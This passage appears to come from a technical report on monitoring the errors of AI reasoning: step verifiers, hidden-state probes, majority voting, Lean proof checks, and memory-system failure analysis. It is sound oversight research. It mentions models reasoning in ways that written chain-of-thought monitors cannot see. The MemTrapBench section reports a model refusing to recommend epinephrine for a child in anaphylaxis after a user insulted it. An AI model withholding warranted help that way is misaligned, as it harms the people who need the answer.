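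Some of those flags are false alarms, while others identify real flaws that didn't change the final answer. The difference matters if people will reuse the reasoning, as they would a proof or a medical explanation. For someone who needs only the final number, both kinds of flag make a step verifier a noisy monitor.

A verifier can also pass every step of a wrong solution. Li and colleagues used one to locate faulty steps for their study of memorised tokens, and they had to exclude wrong solutions in which every step scored above their threshold. The verifier was still useful for choosing examples, but people who use one for everyday monitoring can't exclude the errors it misses.

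Step verifiers can't check reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues found that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

### Reading hidden states during the reasoning

Hidden states may contain information that the written steps leave out. To find out whether they reveal where an attempt fails, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on hard maths problems. They stopped each attempt at many points and had the model continue from there several times. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of continuations from step $t$ that reach the right answer, the best chance still available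 from that step onwards is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \geq t} \hat{p}_{t'}$$

An attempt is defined as unrecoverable from the first step at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. For example, a model might choose a sound approach and then get a sign wrong, after which almost every continuation fails.

Wrong attempts fall into three groups. In a capability gap, the problem was beyond the model from the start. In a near miss, the model could still have succeeded from every point tested. In the rest, a particular step ruined an attempt that could have succeeded. Capability gaps were the most common, and fewer than half of the wrong attempts could ever have succeeded.

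A probe that used the hidden states throughout an attempt predicted, with an AUC of 0.81, whether the answer would be right. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The probe therefore predicted slightly better than text features, which a reader can measure without access to the model.

The probe also missed some kinds of failure more often than others. In the larger model, it gave at least an even chance of success to 47% of near misses and to 81% of attempts ruined by a single identifiable step, so a user who relied on it would miss most failures of the second kind. A probe trained differently on the same hidden states ranked the two kinds in the opposite order. What a probe detects evidently depends a good deal on how it is trained.

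The probes were even worse at locating the step that ruined the reasoning. That step typically came 70% to 75% of the way through, and a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through did at least as well as any single probe. In the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step failed to beat the rule in all ten runs. Better probes may be possible, because the labels came from only a few continuations at each point and the software sometimes read the hidden state at the wrong position.

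A search that used the continuations directly located the step to within two places in 80.4% of cases. This figure overstates the search's accuracy, because the same continuations were used to define the correct step. The search also needs the correct answer to score each continuation, so it can help developers study failures and label training data, but it can't monitor reasoning on problems whose answers are unknown.

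For simple sums, hidden states look more promising. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the correct sum from them more than 90% of the time, even when the model wrote a wrong one. However, the probes might have learned to do the addition themselves. They could then still catch errors, but their accuracy would not be evidence of what the model had computed.

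### Comparing independent attempts

A monitor can also have the model solve the problem again from the beginning. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of five are right is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

Taking the majority answer from five independent samples helps with occasional reasoning slips. If a derivation is right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability $0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078$, or about 68%. But if a retrieval is wrong 95% of the time, voting raises the error rate to about 99.9%.

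The 68% figure applies if the right answer needs three votes to win. If no two wrong answers matched, two right answers would also win, and the figure would rise to 91%. The real benefit therefore depends on how often wrong attempts agree, and Shen and Yao found that they often do.

The formula also applies only when every problem has the same chance of success. Suppose a model always solves half of its problems and solves the other half on 20% of attempts. Its average is still 60%, but a majority vote over five attempts is right on only 6% of the harder problems, so voting lowers overall accuracy to 53%.

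Lugoloobi and colleagues report maths results that show the difference. The last column applies the formula to the accuracy of a single answer.

| Model | Single answer | Most common of five | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.5% | 58.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 76.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.9% | 82.7% | 94.9% |

The two maths models gained far less than the formula predicts, probably because most of their remaining errors were on problems they usually got wrong. The weakest model gained slightly more than predicted, which can happen when wrong answers differ from each other, so two matching right answers are enough to win.

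Like semantic entropy, voting can't flag an error that every attempt repeats. The attempts also need enough tokens to finish, because a short limit can make a capable model look incapable. Bulut gave two small models increasing token limits on problems they hadn't solved almost immediately. Ministral 3B solved none of them with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, while Gemma 4 E4B stayed at 10% to 12%.

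### Testing the finished result

Unlike a vote, an outside test can pick out a right answer that is in the minority. If each attempt at a program is right 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of five is right is $1 - 0.4^5$, or 99%. At 5% per attempt, the chance is still 23%. Running the programs against a reliable set of tests would find a right one if it exists. However, tests cover only the cases their writer thought of, so a program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs.

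Most written solutions come without tests, but a monitor can sometimes make one. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) treats a solution to a GSM8K problem as a small program and uses its steps to predict the answer to an altered version of the problem. The test rejects the solution if the prediction is wrong. It rejected 83.6% of wrong solutions but also 45.5% of correct ones. Passing the test was more informative than failing it. A pass raised the probability that a solution was correct from 31.6% to 60.6%, which still left about four in ten passing solutions wrong.

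Mathematics allows a much stricter check. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Every statement in that language has one exact meaning, and each part of a proof lists what it assumes and what it establishes, so Lean can verify each step mechanically, however convincing the argument sounds. Lean addresses a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a bottleneck of trust, since no mathematician can personally verify every result.

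In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians.

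That is about 325 papers with code and 397 without. If a paper's main theorem has a complete Lean proof, readers don't have to search the argument for a wrong sign, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. For the other papers, a person or another model has to check every step, and step verifiers still make errors.

Formal proofs used to take too long to write for this to be practical. Barkallah and colleagues note that Lean's libraries lack much of modern research mathematics, and that translating a research proof into Lean can take experts months or years. Models are now reducing that work. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a problem into Lean and writes a proof that a separate program checks. In some cases, AxiomProver produced a complete proof of an open research problem in about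 24 hours.

People still have to check what the code proves. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a review of formal proofs by the company noze, describes several ways a certificate can mislead. Lean lets an author fill a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", and everything built on that gap also passes. Some shortcuts hand part of the checking to other software, which readers also have to trust.

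The formal statement can also differ from the claim in the paper. If the statement has a wrong sign, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different theorem and give no warning. Someone has to compare the statement with the original claim, but that usually means reading a few lines and their definitions instead of the whole proof.

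## Checking answers that need both recall and reasoning

A proof checker can verify every step of a derivation but not a date the model recalled, so an answer that depends on both reasoning and recall needs two kinds of check. A developer with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each.

### Where a repair helps most

Take the earlier question about how many years apart two composers were born. Suppose a model recalls each date correctly 90% of the time and subtracts correctly 95% of the time. If any mistake spoils the answer, the model is right with probability

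$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.77$$

Now take an engineering calculation that starts from one recalled density, right 90% of the time, and continues for 20 steps, each right 98% of the time. The model is right with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.98^{20} \approx 0.60$$

A check that corrects 80% of one kind of error would raise the reliability of a recalled fact from 90% to 98%, the subtraction from 95% to 99%, or a calculation step from 98% to 99.6%.

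| Task | No repair | Recall repaired | Reasoning repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, one combining step | 77% | 91% | 80% | 95% |
| One fact, 20 steps | 60% | 65% | 83% | 90% |

A single calculation step is much more reliable than the recalled density, but there are 20 steps that could go wrong. With one recalled fact and steps this reliable, repairing the steps is the better choice when there are six or more.

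The table leaves out how much work each check takes. Checking the density takes one check and adds 5 percentage points, while checking the steps takes 20 checks and adds 23 points, or slightly more than one point each. If every check takes the same amount of work, the developer should check the density first and then as many steps as resources allow. But a fact check may need several web searches. If it takes more than about five times as much work as a step check, the developer should check the steps first.

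### When errors are linked

These calculations assume that errors are independent, that the model never recovers from one, and that any error makes the final answer wrong, but each of these assumptions can be false.

A model that knows little about a period of music may get both composers' dates wrong. In the extreme case, where the two dates are always both right or both wrong, the model answers 86% of the questions correctly, and repairing recall adds about 8 points instead of 14. In a long calculation, an early mistake can make later ones more likely, so repairing early steps may help more than the formula predicts. If the model often corrects or bypasses its mistakes, repairs will help less.

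Recall can also depend on the reasoning around it. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-4B on 2,500 problems. A much larger model judged the answers and located the faulty step in each wrong one. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model turned the fact into a standalone question for the smaller model. In nearly 70% of these cases, the smaller model answered correctly, although it had got the same fact wrong in its reasoning.

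A tester who uses this procedure should also rerun the step in its original context several times. Some errors disappear on a second attempt whatever the context, so a correct answer to the separate question doesn't by itself show that the reasoning interfered.

For the composer question, a developer should therefore measure the 90% figure inside complete answers, because asking for the dates alone may make recall look too reliable. Asking for the dates alone is still an easy way to check a finished answer, since a mismatch reveals a possible error without a search. It won't reveal a false date that the model gives in both settings.

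### Which part fails in medicine

Medicine provides some direct evidence because physicians can judge whether an error came from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining errors to faulty causal or temporal reasoning.

*Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* describes an error of this kind. Several models attributed a patient's dry cough to an ACE inhibitor. Drugs of this type can cause a dry cough, but this patient's cough had started before they took the drug. A search confirming that ACE inhibitors can cause coughs would have made the wrong answer look better supported.

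The 64–72% figure doesn't mean that recall is a minor problem in medicine generally. In the study's first version, the models worked from published case records, so the prompt supplied many of the facts they needed. A chain of thought also helps models recall stored facts, so fewer of the remaining errors are likely to be recall failures.

The errors were also hard to label. Seven annotators with medical expertise reviewed answers about 20 cases in that first version, and their average agreement on the type of error was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one patient timeline, one annotator said GPT-4o had left out an earlier gastric bypass, another said it had mishandled the dates of two doctor's visits, and a third said it had put findings at the wrong times. A label such as "temporal reasoning" may therefore depend on which annotator applies it.

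In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern when they tested 11 models on 7,031 questions about medical images. Each model described the image, recalled relevant medical knowledge and then combined the two. The researchers replaced the description, the knowledge or both with a reference version and let the model finish. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points.

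| Part replaced | MedXpertQA | MedFrameQA | PathVQA | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 13.8 | 13.2 | 12.7 | 15.5 |
| Knowledge | 33.4 | 15.7 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| Both | 43.4 | 24.7 | 22.1 | 20.0 |

On MedXpertQA, replacing both raised average accuracy from about 43% to 86%, so faulty reasoning from correct premises can explain only a minority of the original errors. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not the main bottleneck.

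This probably understates the role of reasoning. Another model wrote the reference versions, and the researchers kept only those that supported the correct answer, so some of the supplied "knowledge" may point towards that answer. On MedXpertQA, supplying the reference knowledge corrected 64% of wrong answers but made 10% of right ones wrong.

The two medical studies used different tasks. Putting a long patient history in order gives a model many chances to make a reasoning mistake, whereas a specialist question about one image may depend on a single rare fact. A developer therefore can't safely assume that an error rate measured on one task applies to another, even in the same field.

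### Memory stored outside the model

Retrieval is easier to inspect when the facts are stored outside the model's weights. In an external memory, software saves notes from earlier conversations, searches them for each new question and adds the most relevant to the prompt. A developer can read what the user told the system, what the software stored and what the search returned. *Tracing and Attributing Errors in Large Language Model Memory Systems* (2026) builds on this by turning a memory system into a graph that traces how information moves through it. No comparable record exists for facts in the weights, where many facts share the same numbers.

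Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, used this advantage to separate four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The stored note loses an important detail | A deadly peanut allergy becomes just a peanut allergy |
| Storage | The system fails to add or update a fact | Dan now hates pizza, but the memory still has him liking it |
| Retrieval | The search misses a stored fact | The system finds one link in a chain of facts but not the next |
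| Reasoning | The model misuses the correct memory | The model ignores a condition in the retrieved note |

Five sets of questions were designed to provoke particular failures. One set pairs a statement that someone does something only under a certain condition with a question about a specific situation. In another, a fedora, a beanie and a bucket hat are mentioned in separate conversations, and the question is which hats to pack for mixed weather. The other three sets contain harder conditional questions, questions about the wrong person, and questions that require a chain of facts.

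After each answer, GPT-5-mini compared the stored and retrieved notes with the facts the model needed. It checked whether the system had stored each fact, kept its important details, retrieved it and used it correctly. The first failed check determined the label.

The researchers compared 364 of these labels with human judgements, and 98.4% matched. GPT-5-mini had labelled 150 of these cases as correct. It attributed the 214 failures to retrieval (104, or 49%), storage (56, or 26%) and summaries (54, or 25%), and none to reasoning.

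These shares combine four memory systems and come from questions designed to make memory fail, so they aren't estimates of failure rates in ordinary use. The systems had different weaknesses. StructMem, which stores facts as a network of relationships, did well on chains of facts but badly on questions such as the one about hats. Mem0, which stores short separate facts, was the opposite.

Fixing one stage can also make another worse. Garg and colleagues stored whole conversations word for word, which eliminated summary and storage errors but made it harder to find every relevant fact.

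*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested less artificial questions about long conversations. Across nine combinations of storage and search methods, retrieval failed on 11–46% of the 1,540 questions, while the model misused retrieved memories on only 4–8%. The 4–8% may be an overestimate, because it includes questions for which the search returned one relevant note but may have missed others.

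Better retrieval changes the mix of remaining errors. When the system stored the original text and searched it by keyword, retrieval failed on 35.3% of questions and the model misused memories on 5.1%. A more thorough search cut retrieval failures to 11.4%, while misuse rose slightly to 6.2%. Misuse therefore grew from about an eighth of all errors to about a third.

### Why a retrieval log is not enough

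A log can show that the right note was in the prompt, but not what the model did with it. *MemFail* gives the example of Nacho, a terrier who barks at passers-by for four minutes, but only when he is on the upstairs balcony. The system retrieved two notes that linked this routine to the balcony. When asked about Nacho at the front door downstairs, the model still answered that he would probably start barking, because he might trot upstairs first.

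Garg and colleagues classify this as a reasoning failure, but the label is debatable because the summary and the reasoning probably both contributed. In the original, Nacho "only" barks from the balcony. One of the retrieved notes weakened this to "usually", and the model then added a trip upstairs that nothing in the notes supported.

*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. In one conversation, a user explains that epinephrine, the standard emergency treatment for a severe allergic reaction, is unsafe for a child with a rare condition. The user then asks about a different, healthy child in anaphylactic shock after a bee sting, and the model correctly recommends epinephrine. In a second version, the user also insults the model for having recommended the drug for the first child, and the model refuses to recommend it for the healthy one.

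Both histories limit the danger to the first child, so a log would show the correct medical fact each time. Removing the abuse from a set of similar conversations raised the correctness score from 66% to 91%. The researchers designed these conversations as traps, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the results show that a model can have the right fact in its prompt and still draw the wrong conclusion from the history around it.

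A tester can find out how a model uses a memory by removing it and asking the question again, as Yuan and colleagues did, but changing the memory is more informative. For example, if the note instead said that Nacho barks only at the front door, the answer should change to a clear yes. A model that still answered "probably" would not be applying the stored condition.

### Scoring monitors by cause

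A monitor's overall score depends on the mix of errors in the test. In 100 attempts at the composer question, the model would make about 20 recall errors and five subtraction errors. In 100 attempts at the engineering calculation, it would make about ten recall errors and 40 step errors. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of recall errors and 20% of reasoning errors:

| Task | Recall errors caught | Reasoning errors caught | All errors caught |
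|---|---|---|---|
| Composers | 16 of 20 | 1 of 5 | 68% |
| Engineering | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 32% |

The monitor detects each kind of error equally well in both tasks, but its overall score is more than twice as high on the composer question.

How well a monitor works depends on the kind of error. For stored falsehoods, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) rates uncertainty as a weak signal and outside evidence as the most direct check. On GSM8K maths problems, methods based on uncertainty or hidden states worked better than methods that altered the prompt. Kim and colleagues found that detectors struggled with errors that rewording could not correct, especially when the prompt invited the model to express doubt.

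A monitor that detects one kind of error well can do worse than chance on another. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several scores calculated from a model's internal activity. Two had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.96 for irrelevant answers but were far below chance (0.5) for incoherent ones. Another was nearly perfect on incoherent answers. These categories describe how an answer is wrong rather than why, but averaging a monitor's results over errors with different causes can hide the same problem.

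### Dividing the checks

A developer can use the following procedure to decide where to check:

1. **Collect errors from the actual task.** With 200 wrong answers, an estimate that 60% involve recall has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. With 50, the margin is about 14 points.
2. **Label each error by cause.** Check the recalled facts against a source, then give the model the correct facts and rerun the question several times. If the answer becomes reliably correct, recall was probably responsible. If it stays wrong, look for a faulty step. Allow more than one label, since about 8% of wrong answers in the engineering example would contain both kinds of error. Have two people label some of the same answers to see how far they agree.
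3. **Estimate the rate of each error.** Divide recall errors by the number of facts recalled, and reasoning errors by the number of steps. Include a sample of correct answers, because some contain mistakes that didn't affect the result.
4. **Place the checks.** For each possible check, estimate how many wrong answers it would correct and divide by its cost. Start with the highest figure. Count corrections rather than warnings, since a monitor may flag a false fact without supplying the true one.
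5. **Score every monitor separately for each cause.** Use errors that played no part in building the monitor, and measure false alarms on correct facts and correct steps separately. If the test contains only ten recall errors, each one changes the recall score by ten points, so the rarer cause may need extra examples.
6. **Label a new sample after each major repair.** The remaining errors will have a different mix of causes, and the best place for the next check may have changed.
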